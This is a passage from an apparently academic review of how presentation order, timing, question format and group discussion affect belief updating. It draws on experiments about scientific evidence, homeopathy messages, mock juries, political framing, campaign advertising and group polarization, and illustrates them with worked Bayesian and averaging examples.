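Schreiner, Rebholz and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Scientific Evidence Presentation Formats Point to a Memory-Sampling Mechanism*, compared presenting study results together with presenting them in sequence, using 930 US residents. Participants rated how strongly they believed several psychological hypotheses, read the results of invented studies of each one, and rated their belief again. Their beliefs changed more when they saw the results together. Participants gave one rating before the results and one after them in both formats, so response mode did not vary with presentation format.

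A preprint, *Investigating Factors Influencing Audiences’ Integration of Scientific Evidence*, reports the same finding from data collected in May 2023, when participants saw all the results either on one page or on successive pages. It very probably describes the same participants as the 2026 conference abstract, so the two reports should not be counted as separate confirmations. The project record, *Modulation of Evidence-Based Belief Updating by Presentation Format and Evidence Sorting* (Rebholz, Landrum and colleagues, 2023), sets out this design and names the same four researchers as the abstract. The preprint and the abstract also both report that people changed their beliefs less if they considered themselves expert on the topic, and more if they trusted science or scored higher on scientific literacy.

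The two reports' findings about order can both be true because they describe different comparisons. In the preprint, arranging the results chronologically made no difference, although results on later pages had more weight. The conference abstract compares different orders of supporting and contrary results. The more strongly participants believed a hypothesis beforehand, the more they changed their belief when the supporting results came after the contrary ones, compared with the reverse or an alternating order.

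Schreiner and colleagues conclude that people store the individual results, then retrieve and combine them when they have to make a judgment. On this view, a single page helps because the reader does not have to remember earlier results. This conclusion is reasonable, but base-rate neglect would also produce recency and smaller changes of belief when agreeing evidence arrives in separate steps, and it requires no memory of the individual results. Asking participants afterwards which results they remembered would help distinguish the two explanations.

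*On the Detection of “Alternative Facts” in Environmental Messages*, by Guath and Juslin, provides some evidence on the combination rule. In two online experiments, participants rated the probability of an energy crisis from statements about how likely it was beforehand, how strong the new evidence was and how reliable its source was. Some saw the statements together and others saw them one at a time.

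Participants combined the statements by multiplication, as Bayes' rule requires, so the effect of one statement depended on the others. Suppose a report has likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2, but its source is informed only half the time and otherwise guesses. The likelihoods become 0.65 and 0.35, and their ratio falls from 4 to 1.9. If the source always guesses, the ratio is 1, and the strength of the report no longer matters. Someone who added points for strong evidence and for a reliable source would still give the report some credit.

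However, the finding does not favour the sequential model over the integrative one, because Guath and Juslin's statements were parts of one calculation about one source.

The format did affect the weights. Source reliability counted for more when the statements came one at a time, even when it came next to last, so recency is unlikely to explain the effect. A statement about reliability may attract more attention when it appears alone, whereas readers of a crowded page may concentrate on the evidence itself. If so, a warning about a programme's poor record would influence the resident more on its own than in the middle of the report.

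### Asking a question halfway

Researchers can also create an order effect by how they ask for people's opinions. *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026), published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, describes three experiments with 1,124 people in Germany who believed that homeopathy works. Participants read one text describing individual studies that had found homeopathy effective and another explaining the scientific consensus that it works no better than a placebo.

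In the first two experiments, participants rated the trustworthiness of research on homeopathy after each text. The average ratings were 5.4 and 5.6 out of 7 among those who had just read about the favourable studies, and 4.8 in both experiments among those who had just read about the consensus. At the end, all participants said whether they thought homeopathy was effective or ineffective, or that they were unsure. Those who had read about the favourable studies first were about 15 percentage points more likely to say it was ineffective.

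The consensus had more effect when it came last, which is a recency effect. The proposed explanation is that people want to be consistent. Someone who has just called the research trustworthy finds it awkward to dismiss it when its overall conclusion turns out to be unwelcome, whereas someone who reads the consensus first can call the research untrustworthy straight away.

The third experiment left out the halfway question for some participants. With the question, reading the favourable studies first again made people more likely to reject homeopathy, by 18 points. Without it, that order made them 3 points less likely to do so, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had preregistered (committed in advance to) the comparison of reading orders with the question, but not the comparison between the conditions with and without it. The difference between those conditions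 was statistically significant, but it is less secure because it was not preregistered.

The belief-adjustment model offers another explanation. By interrupting participants, the question may have encouraged them to process the texts step by step, which the model associates with recency. The two explanations would predict different results if the halfway question asked directly whether homeopathy works. Step-by-step processing should still produce recency, but people's desire to stay consistent with the answer they had just given should produce primacy.

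Recency can occur without a halfway question. The homeopathy article cites a 2024 experiment by Wang and Huang on in-person teaching during the pandemic, in which a message challenging people's views changed those views more when it followed a message supporting them. Only one of the messages was a narrative, which might have contributed to the effect.

The question also did not make two-sided information more persuasive than the consensus alone. Participants who read only about the consensus abandoned their belief most often. The favourable studies were evidence for homeopathy, so people who read them had some reason to keep believing in it.

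### The order of evidence in legal cases

Trials have a fixed order, so order effects in court would favour one side systematically. In England the defence may address the court last, while in US federal trials the prosecution closes with a rebuttal. Experiments disagree on which side benefits. Donald Pennington found in 1982 that mock jurors convicted more often when the witnesses suggesting guilt came first. Costabile and Klein found in 2005 that a piece of incriminating evidence led to more guilty verdicts when the last witness gave it.

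In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado (2025) suspected that response mode explained the disagreement. They wrote a case loosely modelled on that of Sally Clark, an English mother whose convictions for murdering her two baby sons were quashed on appeal in 2003. Their case included four pieces of evidence for the prosecution and four for the defence. In the first study, 159 people read one side's evidence and then the other's. Some estimated the probability of guilt after each piece, and the rest only after each set of four.

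Among people who judged every piece, the final estimate averaged 67 per cent when the prosecution came last and 48 per cent when the defence did. Their verdicts differed in the same direction. Among people who judged each set as a whole, neither the estimates nor the verdicts differed significantly between the two orders.

The people who judged each set as a whole also answered a question halfway, after the first side's evidence, but showed no clear order effect. An interruption is therefore not enough to cause recency. This supports the consistency explanation of the homeopathy experiments, because that explanation depends on asking people whether they trust research that both texts relied on. Estimating the probability of guilt does not commit a juror to trusting the other side's witnesses.

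In a second study, 93 people judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and the second side's as a set. The estimates were 61 per cent with the prosecution last and 55 per cent with the defence last. Qiao and Lagnado conclude that recency occurs only when people judge the last side's evidence piece by piece. This is likely but not certain. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study was small, and its results are compatible with a true difference of up to about 15 points. A more direct test would reverse the design, so that people judge the first side's evidence as a set and the second side's piece by piece.

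Participants also estimated how probable the evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were innocent, so Qiao and Lagnado could apply Bayes' rule to each person's estimates. When participants judged one piece of evidence at a time, their new beliefs did not differ significantly at any step from those calculated with Bayes' rule.

This seems to conflict with the recency effect, but the likelihoods people assigned to the evidence may have depended on the order in which they heard it. A medical finding may seem more incriminating to someone who has already heard the defence's explanation of it than to someone who has not. People could then follow Bayes' rule at every step and still reach different conclusions when the order changed. Small errors could also have accumulated, because the estimates did differ from the calculated values when all the steps were taken together.

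When people judged a whole set of evidence, their beliefs moved further than their own probability estimates implied. After hearing the prosecution and then the defence, they put the probability of guilt at 50 per cent in the first study and 55 per cent in the second, while the calculation from their estimates gave 63 and 70 per cent. Participants may have misjudged how probable the four pieces of evidence were in combination, rather than overreacted to them. Suppose each piece is independent and has a probability of 0.4 if the defendant is guilty and 0.8 if innocent. The whole set then has probabilities of 0.026 and 0.41, a ratio of about 1 to 16. Someone who instead gives the probabilities of a typical piece, 0.4 and 0.8, implies a ratio of 1 to 2. The calculation would then predict too small a change, even if the person's judgment of guilt was reasonable.

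Expert witnesses also have to decide in what order to examine the evidence. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, surveyed 52 legal psychologists about an imaginary case in which a child alleged sexual abuse. The case file contained a recording of the child's police interview, a transcript of it and a statement from the suspect. About 37 per cent would start with the transcript, followed by the recording and the statement, while 31 per cent would start with the recording, followed by the transcript and the statement. Some respondents thought the recording was the least biased evidence, and others worried that the child's visible emotions would influence them. The survey asked only about preferences, so it does not show what effect the order would have.

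Otgaar and colleagues also describe two experiments in which order did matter. In one, by Stone in 1969, students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict partway through and tended to repeat it at the end. They may have felt committed to their earlier answer, but students who found the evidence weak at first may also have continued to find it weak. In the other, by Entin and Serfaty, students estimated the chance of a military attack from reports by experts and friends. The primacy effect depended on the source. When it came first, a confirming report from an expert raised the estimate, and a disconfirming report from a friend lowered it.

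Otgaar and colleagues recommend that experts record whether their conclusion has changed after each new piece of evidence, to make their reasoning easier to check. Qiao and Lagnado's results suggest that this could lead to recency, because judging piece by piece was the procedure that produced it in their experiments. Reviewing all the evidence together before reaching a final conclusion could reduce this risk, but the experiments did not test this.

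### Which predictions of the belief-adjustment model survive

The best-supported prediction is that judging conflicting evidence piece by piece produces recency. Qiao and Lagnado found this with legal evidence, as others had with signals and cards. A 2009 experiment by M. J. Smith, Greenlees and Manley was an exception. Participants watched a video of an ultimate frisbee player whose skills appeared in either improving or worsening order. Most groups showed primacy. The group that made full assessments after each skill showed no order effect, so step-by-step judgment removed the primacy without producing recency.

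The same experiment also supports the prediction that people who answer only at the end of a short, simple series show primacy. Two experiments by Hendrick and Costantini, in *Number averaging behavior*, support it too. Participants guessed the average of a series of numbers only after seeing them all, and the earlier numbers influenced their guesses much more than the later ones. The task involved no persuasion and no reason to defend an opinion, so neither is necessary for primacy.

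The model predicts recency for short but complex series, even when people answer only at the end. Costabile and Klein found recency, but Qiao and Lagnado found no significant order effect when people judged whole sets of evidence. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that their case may not have been complex enough to make people process it step by step. But the model predicts primacy for simple cases, and they did not find that either. They prefer to explain their results with the story model, in which jurors fit all the evidence into one account and the order of the two sides matters little.

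Schreiner and colleagues' comparison of formats is also difficult for the model to explain. Suppose a person starts at 0.5 and reads three supporting results of +0.4 and one contrary result of −0.4. In the model, one adjustment to their average gives a belief of 0.60. Four separate adjustments give between 0.54 and 0.85, depending on where the contrary result comes, with an average of 0.72. If people update on each page, spreading the results over several pages should therefore change belief more, but it changed belief less. The model avoids this prediction only if people who read successive pages wait until the end to update, but then it does not explain why the format mattered.

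In evaluation mode, the model predicts that the size of the order effect does not depend on the starting belief, and this holds for any number of items. Schreiner and colleagues found that the order effect did depend on the starting belief. The model can be reconciled with this finding only if sensitivity to evidence varies with what people already believe, as it would with a confirmation filter.

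## Survey experiments on political messages over days and weeks

Most experiments on the order of messages last less than an hour, but a town's residents hear arguments about a bypass over weeks. Political scientists imitate this slower pace with panel surveys. Participants read an article and give their opinion, then give it again days or weeks later, sometimes after reading a second article.

The articles usually share basic facts but differ in their frame, the consideration they stress. One article about the bypass might focus on the lorries it would take out of the town centre, and another on the woodland it would destroy. Both can be accurate, so again there is no correct opinion to compare people's opinions with.

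A frame also works differently from a report with a likelihood. Lecheler (2010) explains in *Framing politics* that researchers have traditionally thought frames change how much weight people give to considerations they already have. Suppose the resident rates the bypass at +2 for its effect on traffic and −2 for its effect on the woodland. With equal weights, the resident's opinion is 0. An article about lorries might raise the weight on traffic from 0.5 to 0.7, which makes the opinion 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = +0.8. An article about the woodland, read straight afterwards, would return the weights to 0.5 and the opinion to 0.

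If two weeks pass between the articles, the weight on traffic might drift from 0.7 to 0.6. The woodland article would then lower it to 0.4, and the resident would end at −0.4. The same two articles would produce a different opinion, even though the resident reacted to the second one in the same way. Some frames also give people new information. Slothuus found in 2008 that this was the main way frames affected people with moderate political knowledge.

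### Opposing frames received together

For a long time, framing experiments showed each person only one frame, which tends to exaggerate the power of frames in a debate where both sides speak. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) therefore gave some people one frame, others the same side's case more than once, and others opposing frames together. They asked adults and college students about a plan to manage urban growth and the right of an extremist group to hold a rally. A frame for the rally could stress free speech, and one against it could stress public safety.

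When both sides had strong frames, their effects tended to cancel, leaving average opinion close to what it would have been without them. The effects did not always cancel, because one side's frame was sometimes stronger. A frame's strength mattered more than how often people received it. In related work, Chong and Druckman defined strength by qualities such as the source's credibility and the frame's connection with widely shared values. They argued that seeing competing frames encourages people to compare the frames' merits, which makes people more likely to reject the weaker one.

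A group's average opinion can stay the same even when its members' opinions change. Lecheler describes an experiment by Sniderman and Theriault (2004) in which people who saw two competing frames at once relied more on their personal beliefs than people who saw only one. Someone who cares most about free speech may take the free-speech frame as a reason to support the rally and dismiss the other frame, while someone who fears disorder does the reverse. Their opinions would move apart, but the group's average would be the same as if both had ignored the frames. Researchers can distinguish these cases by checking whether opinions follow people's values more closely after both frames than after neither.

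Experimenters also learn little about the combination rule when two frames cancel, because multiplying and averaging then give the same result. To find out which rule people use, they have to present frames that support the same side, or frames of clearly unequal strength.

### The same frames days or weeks apart

In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman then separated the opposing frames in time. They ran one experiment on the Patriot Act, the American law that expanded government surveillance powers after the attacks of September 2001, and another on urban growth. People who received competing messages together again ended up with opinions near the middle. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had decayed.

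Not everyone showed this recency effect. People who judged the messages as they read them had more stable opinions and gave more weight to the earlier message. In the Patriot Act experiment, Chong and Druckman tried to encourage this online processing in some participants by asking them to rate how far each statement raised or lowered their support for the law. They tried to encourage memory-based processing in others by asking them to rate how dynamic the wording was, which draws attention away from the merits. In the urban growth experiment, they instead measured people's need to evaluate, a tendency to form opinions about most things.

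Forgetting can explain why people who relied on memory favored the later message. It cannot explain why those who kept a running judgment held to the earlier one, since a running judgment that treats both messages alike should end in the middle. This primacy effect needs another explanation, such as a confirmation filter that weakens the second message or a reluctance to reopen a question that seems settled.

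Timing also affected weak frames. In an earlier version of the work, which Lecheler quotes, Chong and Druckman reported that people are "susceptible to the most recent frame they encounter, including weak frames". In their account of simultaneous competition, by contrast, comparison exposes a frame's weakness. People may judge a weak argument less critically when its rival is absent, or the weak frame may have no more influence than before and only seem powerful because the strong one has faded.

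Suppose opinion starts at 4 on a seven-point scale. A strong frame raises it by 0.8, and a weak opposing frame lowers it by 0.3. If people see both at once, opinion ends at 4.5. If the weak frame comes later, when only 40 per cent of the strong frame's effect remains, opinion ends at 4 + 0.32 − 0.3 = 4.02. The strong frame's advantage has almost disappeared, but the weak frame lowered opinion by 0.3 in both cases. To show that people no longer compared the frames critically, a study would have to find that the weak frame's own effect was larger when it arrived alone.

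### A Dutch experiment with four delays

Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese varied the delay. They surveyed 1,324 people from a representative Dutch panel about Bulgaria and Romania, which had joined the European Union in January 2007. Everyone read an article that stressed either the economic opportunities or the risks of investment in the two countries. Just afterwards, readers of the opportunity article rated the benefits at 4.27 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.29 for readers of the risk article.

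Each person answered the same questions again after 15 minutes, one day, one week or two weeks. Before answering, some read a second article with the same frame, some read one with the opposite frame, and the rest read nothing more. Each group that received opposite frames had 21 to 41 people. In the table below, the arrows run from the average rating after the first article to the average rating after the second. The last column is the final rating of the people who read about the opportunities last minus that of the people who read about the risks last.

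| Delay | Opportunity, then risk | Risk, then opportunity | Advantage of the later article |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4.10 → 3.86 | 2.71 → 3.33 | −0.53 |
| One day | 4.14 → 3.81 | 3.32 → 3.92 | +0.11 |
| One week | 4.45 → 3.97 | 3.39 → 4.03 | +0.06 |
| Two weeks | 4.46 → 3.51 | 3.38 → 3.94 | +0.43 |

An order effect is a difference between the final opinions of people who received the same messages in opposite orders. Here the final opinions were very similar. Weighted by group size, they average 3.79 when the risk article came last and 3.86 when the opportunity article did. Lecheler concludes that recency dominates, because the second article moved opinion in its own direction in all eight groups, significantly in six. That movement doesn't establish recency, since a person who showed none would also move towards the second article, which is new evidence for the other side.

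If only the latest article had counted, these two averages should have been almost a full point apart, as they were after the first article. They differed by 0.08, and given the spread of the answers, the true difference is unlikely to be more than about 0.4. On this measure, the opposing frames largely cancelled even though people read them at different times, much as they would have if read together. This differs from Chong and Druckman's result and weakens the usual description of the Dutch experiment as confirming it.

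There is still a hint that delay matters, because the later article's advantage goes from −0.53 after 15 minutes to +0.43 after two weeks, as expected if readers forget. But this change depends heavily on one small group. The 21 people who read about the risks and then, 15 minutes later, about the opportunities started at only 2.71, whereas all readers of the risk article who answered again after 15 minutes had started at 3.30. Since people were assigned to groups at random, the low start was probably due to chance. It made the final comparison look like primacy, and some of the group's later rise may have been a return to a more typical answer.

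Lecheler also expected people who knew more about politics to resist the latest frame. Among those who read the risk article 15 minutes after the opportunity article, the 14 less knowledgeable people lowered their rating by 0.67, and the 11 more knowledgeable ones by 0.14. In the reverse order, the more knowledgeable people changed their ratings more. In the statistical models, knowledgeable people changed less in one order after 15 minutes and in the other after a day. After two weeks, they changed significantly more in one order. With groups this small and so many comparisons, the evidence that knowledge protects people against recency is weak.

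### What repetition added

In the same experiment, a second article with the same frame made little difference. The average rating changed by at most 0.28, and in three of the eight groups it moved slightly against the frame. Lecheler describes this as consolidation, meaning that repetition kept the first article's effect in place. Lecheler and de Vreese are more cautious in the version published in 2013, *What a Difference a Day Makes*, where they report that repetition did not systematically strengthen the effect but could do so after a short delay.

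Averages that stay flat between the first and second answers do not by themselves show consolidation. The first article's effect might have lasted anyway, in which case the second article did nothing, or it might have faded and the second article might have restored it. The second answers of people who read only one article can distinguish these cases, because they show how much of its effect remained without a reminder.

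The result also doesn't identify how people combine messages. Someone who averages the two articles should not change their opinion when the second has the same value as the first, and someone who multiplies likelihoods should change it only if the second contains something new, which an article that repeats a familiar argument may not. A better test would use two strong arguments on the same side, such as those about lorries and road accidents, and present them together to some people and a week apart to others.

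Later work suggests that a frame's tone matters. *Watching the News Over … and Over Again* (Communication Currents, 2015), researchers' summary of their own work on repeated news, reports that repetition influenced political opinions only when the news was negative. The Dutch figures show no such pattern. A second risk article lowered the average rating after a day and a week, but after 15 minutes and two weeks the rating was slightly higher than before. The effect of repetition probably depends on the issue and the number of articles, so two exposures to one frame are a poor basis for predicting the effect of a campaign that repeats it every night.

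### Forgetting or a different rule

Recency after a delay could mean that people use a different rule to combine messages that are separated in time. It could also mean that they use the same rule but have forgotten part of the first message by the time the second arrives.

Let a favourable message raise opinion by a, and an unfavourable one lower it by b. Let r be the share of the first message's effect that remains when the second arrives. From a neutral opinion N, the two orders give

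favourable first: N + ra − b

unfavourable first: N − rb + a

The two orders lead to opinions that differ by (1 − r)(a + b). Order makes no difference if nothing fades and r is 1, while only the second message counts if the first has faded completely and r is 0. In the Dutch experiment a + b is 0.98, so the advantage of 0.43 after two weeks would correspond to an r of 0.56, with just over half of the first article's effect remaining. This figure is very uncertain but compatible with an earlier study in which Lecheler and de Vreese could still detect the effect of a single article after two weeks.

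The value of this formula is that experimenters can measure r separately, if they include the right groups. Suppose neutral opinion is 4, each message is worth 0.5, and r is 0.4. The groups should then give these averages on the day of the second message:

| What people read | Average opinion if forgetting is the only cause |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0 |
| Favourable message two weeks ago | 4.2 |
| Unfavourable message today | 3.5 |
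| Favourable two weeks ago, unfavourable today | 3.7 |
| Unfavourable two weeks ago, favourable today | 4.3 |
| Both today | 4.0 |

Forgetting alone would explain an observed gap of 0.6 between the two orders. A gap of 0.9 would mean that people were also overreacting to the latest message, perhaps through the contrast effect in the belief-adjustment model. A gap of 0.3 would suggest that the first message, though apparently faded, still affected how people read the second. Without the single-message groups, all three results would look like recency.

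The group that reads both messages today is also essential, because it reads the same messages as the other groups and finishes on the same date. Comparing people who read the messages on separate dates with people who read both two weeks ago would mix the effect of separating the messages with the effect of waiting for the question. In Miller and Campbell's trial experiment, a week's wait before the question was enough to produce primacy.

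Even with a full set of groups, experimenters cannot tell whether a message's effect faded because people forgot the argument or because it came to mind less readily, which psychologists call a loss of accessibility. Lecheler notes that accessibility falls quickly and that forgetting is much slower. Experimenters could separate the two by briefly mentioning the earlier article, without repeating its argument, before asking for an opinion. If the recency effect then disappeared, that would mean people still remembered the argument but had not been consulting it. The integrative model would describe such people well whenever something reminded them of the earlier evidence.

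The early questionnaire may also have reduced recency. Everyone in the Dutch experiment gave an opinion just after the first article, which may have encouraged people to form a judgment they would otherwise have put off. They could have remembered that judgment two weeks later, even after forgetting the article. Asking some people for an opinion only at the end would show how much the early question affected the result. When no one asks for an early opinion, people may hold less firmly to what they thought two weeks ago.

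Finally, some participants do not return for later surveys. Between 60 and 87 per cent of the Dutch participants took part in the second survey, depending on the delay. The return rate was lowest in the one-day group, so it did not simply fall as the delay grew. Still, people who return may be more interested in surveys or politics than those who do not, and may remember more.

### How quickly political advertising fades

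Field experiments test messages outside an artificial reading session. For *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) worked with the Texas governor's 2006 campaign, which used about $2 million of television and radio advertising in the experiment. The researchers randomized when the television advertisements began in each media market and how many ran, and they interviewed about 1,000 registered voters a day. The advertisements strongly affected voting preferences, but the effect disappeared within days.

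Gerber and colleagues thought this pattern fitted priming, in which a message temporarily brings certain considerations to mind, better than online processing. Under online processing, voters update a lasting judgment after each advertisement, so they should have kept most of the change. Such rapid decay would give the last advertiser before an election an advantage even if voters gave equal weight to every advertisement they remembered.

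*How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) studied the 2000 presidential election and the 2006 elections below presidential level. Most of the advertisements' persuasive effect again faded quickly, but in the presidential race some of it lasted at least six weeks. Advertisements in the smaller races had larger immediate effects that faded faster and more completely. Hill and colleagues suggest that voters use both kinds of processing, so that part of each effect depends on short-term memory and part survives in a running judgment.

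A single value of r therefore cannot describe every message. If 20 per cent of an effect is permanent and the rest halves every two days, 60 per cent of the effect remains after two days, about 27 per cent after a week, and never less than 20 per cent. Two opposing advertisements would then show strong recency of nearly the same size whether they ran a week or a month apart. An experiment with only one delay cannot show that the decline levels off.

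Forgetting may not be the only reason a message's effect decays in a real campaign. Opponents reply, new stories displace old ones, and supporters of a candidate who has lost ground may argue harder. The Dutch experiment had almost none of this. Only 6 per cent of participants had come across news on the subject between the surveys, and ten major news outlets published just 20 relevant articles during the study. The delays were therefore unusually free of competing messages, which may be one reason the first article's effect seems to have lasted.

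### Opinions that people already hold firmly

Few Dutch people had given much thought to investment in Bulgaria and Romania. An article on such a subject may be the main basis for a person's opinion, so its effect can be large and then fade. On abortion or immigration, a single article competes with years of earlier arguments.

In the formula, firm views can reduce a and b, the immediate effects of the messages, which shrinks the order effect even if people forget just as quickly. When a + b is 0.2 instead of 1, losing 60 per cent of the first message produces a gap of only 0.12. A researcher who finds no recency effect on a familiar issue therefore cannot conclude that people remember messages about it better. Familiarity may also mean that people heard both frames long before the experiment began. In that case the control group is not neutral, and the messages will look weaker than they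 were when new.

Chong and Druckman studied opinion strength directly in *Counterframing Effects* (2013), an experiment on replies to an earlier frame. They varied when the counter-frame arrived and how often people received it. Both affected its success, but the effects depended on whether people held strong or weak opinions when it arrived. Forgetting may explain this, since waiting helps a frame's opponents if its influence is fading but helps them little if people have already formed a firm opinion from it.

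So the bypass supporters' best time to reply depends on how residents responded to the opponents' leaflet. If most only glanced at it, a reply just before the vote would meet little resistance. If the leaflet started arguments across the town, a late reply would reach people who had already made up their minds, and an earlier one might have had more effect.

Firm opinions can change, at least when exposure is heavy. In *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, to watch its rival CNN for a month during the 2020 election campaign. Although these viewers had strong partisan loyalties, they learned different facts and changed some of their attitudes, including on the pandemic, compared with similar viewers who were not paid to switch.

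The experiment replaced much of one side's coverage with the other's for weeks, though, so it cannot separate the effect of recency from the effect of the amount of new information. To separate the two, researchers would need to show two groups of committed viewers the same month of programmes from both channels. One group would watch the channels in separate fortnights, and the other would watch both on the same evenings.

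## Experiments on discussing the news in groups

Sobkowicz's example of integrative processing was a group of people discussing the news, as the resident and three friends do on Thursday. Political scientists have run experiments similar to this. They ask people to read or watch a news item, have some of them discuss it, and then compare the opinions of the two groups.

### Readers of the same article and readers of different ones

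James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson ran one of the first such experiments, published in *Framing and Deliberation* (2003). Their 261 participants considered a proposal to reform American campaign finance. One article presented reform as a threat to free speech, and another stressed the influence of special interests, which is a reason to support reform.

The experiment had seven conditions. A control group read neither article. Some readers of each article gave their opinion without discussion, some first talked with people who had read the same article, and the rest first talked in groups that included readers of the other article.

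Without discussion, people who had read about special interests supported reform more than people who had read about free speech. This difference stayed the same when people talked with others who had read the same article, but disappeared when they talked in groups that included readers of both articles. Opposing frames cancelled out in much the same way when Chong and Druckman presented them together in print.

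The seven conditions had about 37 people each, and people in the same conversation influence one another, so the groups that talked supply less information than their size suggests. The study found that like-minded conversation changed nothing, but it could therefore have missed a modest effect in either direction. Druckman and Nelson also asked for opinions again ten days later, and by then the articles' effect had vanished even without a mixed discussion, so the mixed discussion had removed an influence that would soon have faded anyway.

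### What the models predict for a conversation

Suppose four people talk, and each started with a prior of 0.5 that reform is a good idea. The special-interests article has a likelihood of 0.7 if reform is a good idea and 0.3 if it is not. These likelihoods are reversed for the free-speech article. The table gives the final belief of someone who read the special-interests article. Someone who read the free-speech article ends up equally far from 0.5 in the other direction.

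| How the person treats the conversation | All four read the same article | Two read each article |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Updates on the article, then on each companion in turn | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Updates on the article, then once on the average of the three companions | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Averages the article and the three companions, then updates once | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Counts each article once, however many people read it | 0.70 | 0.50 |

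The last two rows match both of Druckman and Nelson's findings. The second row fails because it counts three readers of one article as three new sources. In the third row, the gap between the two kinds of reader in a mixed group only shrinks from 0.40 before the conversation to 0.28 after it, whereas the real gap disappeared.

The integrative model therefore fits if people form an opinion only after the conversation, and fits less well if they form one while reading. Someone who multiplies but recognises that the companions are repeating an article would give the same answers. Uneven groups could distinguish the two accounts. If three people have read about special interests and one about free speech, averaging everything gives 0.60, but counting each article once still gives 0.50.

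### People who talked but did not watch

In *No Need to Watch* (2018), Druckman, Matthew Levendusky and Audrey McLain studied how partisan television reaches people who have not watched it, through discussion with others. Some participants only watched partisan coverage, some watched it and then discussed it, and others joined a discussion without having watched anything. Some discussion groups had members from one party, and others were mixed.

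People who joined the discussion without watching the programme also changed their opinions, because those who had watched passed on its message. The message spread more easily in like-minded groups. Studies that compare viewers with non-viewers can therefore underestimate the effect of a partisan channel, because some non-viewers have heard its message from friends.

"Like-minded" means different things in the two experiments. Druckman and Nelson's like-minded groups had read the same article but could hold any political views. In the other experiment, like-minded groups came from the same party. People from one party share loyalties and years of earlier arguments, and can add these to what the programme said. Conversation might therefore strengthen a message among them, even though it did not do so among readers of the same article.

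Someone who did not watch the programme has only the friends' accounts as evidence, and these all come from the same broadcast. If the friends only relayed it, the listener should be no more persuaded than they were. A larger change in the listener's view would suggest that the friends had added their own arguments, that the listener had counted one programme several times, or that the listener wanted to agree with them.

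### Facts that everybody already knows

The integrative formula assumes that the listener has access to everything the sources know. Garold Stasser and William Titus tested this assumption in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), in which groups of students chose among three candidates for president of the student body. When every member had all the information, 83 per cent of groups chose the best candidate. Other groups had the same information between them, but each member had only part of it, and the facts favouring the best candidate were scattered among the members, an arrangement psychologists call a hidden profile. Only 18 per cent of these groups chose the best candidate.

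Suppose there are eight arguments for the bypass and four against, all independent and each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for or against. All four friends know the four arguments against, but each knows only two of those in favour, and no two friends share any of these. With two arguments for and four against, each friend has a belief of 0.31. Someone who knew all twelve arguments should have a belief of 0.84.

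To reach the right answer, the friends have to exchange their arguments, not just pool their verdicts. Averaging four beliefs of 0.31 gives 0.31, and multiplying them gives 0.04, which is even further from the right answer.

Conversation makes this difficult even if nobody is biased. In a simple model that Stasser and Titus developed, each person mentions each fact they know with a fixed probability p, so a fact that n people know comes up with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.3, an argument known to all four friends has a 76 per cent chance of coming up, and an argument known to one has a 30 per cent chance. On average, the friends would then mention about three of the four arguments against the bypass and only 2.4 of the eight in favour. A listener who forgot nothing would know 3.8 arguments for and four against after the conversation, and would still be slightly opposed.

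People in a group can therefore compare their evidence, but they won't necessarily hear all of it. How much a fact influences the group depends on how many members knew it beforehand, which may have little to do with its importance. In Druckman and Nelson's mixed groups, several people had read each article, so either side's case was fairly likely to come up. A single friend who had seen the engineer's interview would find it harder to get that evidence heard.

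### Groups that become more extreme

Group polarization is the tendency of a group that leans one way to lean further that way after talking. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni reported that discussion made French students more favourable to President de Gaulle, whom they already liked, and more critical of Americans, about whom they already had doubts. Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, notes that such shifts occur across many kinds of attitudes. In a 2005 experiment by David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie, residents of two Colorado cities discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions with others from their own city. Residents of liberal Boulder became more liberal, and residents of conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative.

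Groups can polarize even if their members average one another's opinions, provided they give more weight to the more extreme ones, although polarization is often taken as proof that people do not average. Suppose three friends rate the bypass at 6, 7 and 8 out of 10. If everyone adopts the plain average, all three end at 7 and the group's mean does not move. If they give more weight to the keenest friend, the mean can rise as high as 8. No weighted average of their opinions can exceed 8. Most studies report a rise in the group's mean, which rules out only equal weights.

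Because Sobkowicz's integrative formula averages likelihoods instead of opinions, it can give people more extreme beliefs than any of them started with. In the table's third row, four people at 0.70 all move to 0.84. If they then treated one another's updated beliefs as new evidence, they would reach 0.97. Polarization is therefore evidence against models in which people average their opinions, such as DeGroot's, but the integrative formula predicts it whenever people who have already formed an opinion update on like-minded friends.

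Two explanations of polarization have dominated the research. One is that people compare themselves with the rest of the group and want to go at least as far as the others in the direction the group approves of. The other is that they hear new arguments, most of which favour the side the group already leans towards. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review of the experiments found support for both explanations, but more for the second.

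The second explanation does not depend on social pressure. Suppose each friend knows two arguments for the bypass and one against, again with likelihood ratios of 1.5. The friends all know different arguments for it but the same argument against it. Each friend starts at 0.60. If they share everything, each knows eight arguments for and one against, and multiplying the likelihood ratios moves each of them to 0.94. If they averaged the arguments instead, each friend would move only from 0.53 to 0.58.

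This may be why Druckman and Nelson's like-minded groups did not polarize. Their members had just read the same article, so the arguments freshest in their minds were ones that everybody knew. It also means that a group facing a hidden profile and a polarizing group can have similar conversations. The difference is whether the arguments people have not yet heard favour the group's side.

### Random seating at a town meeting

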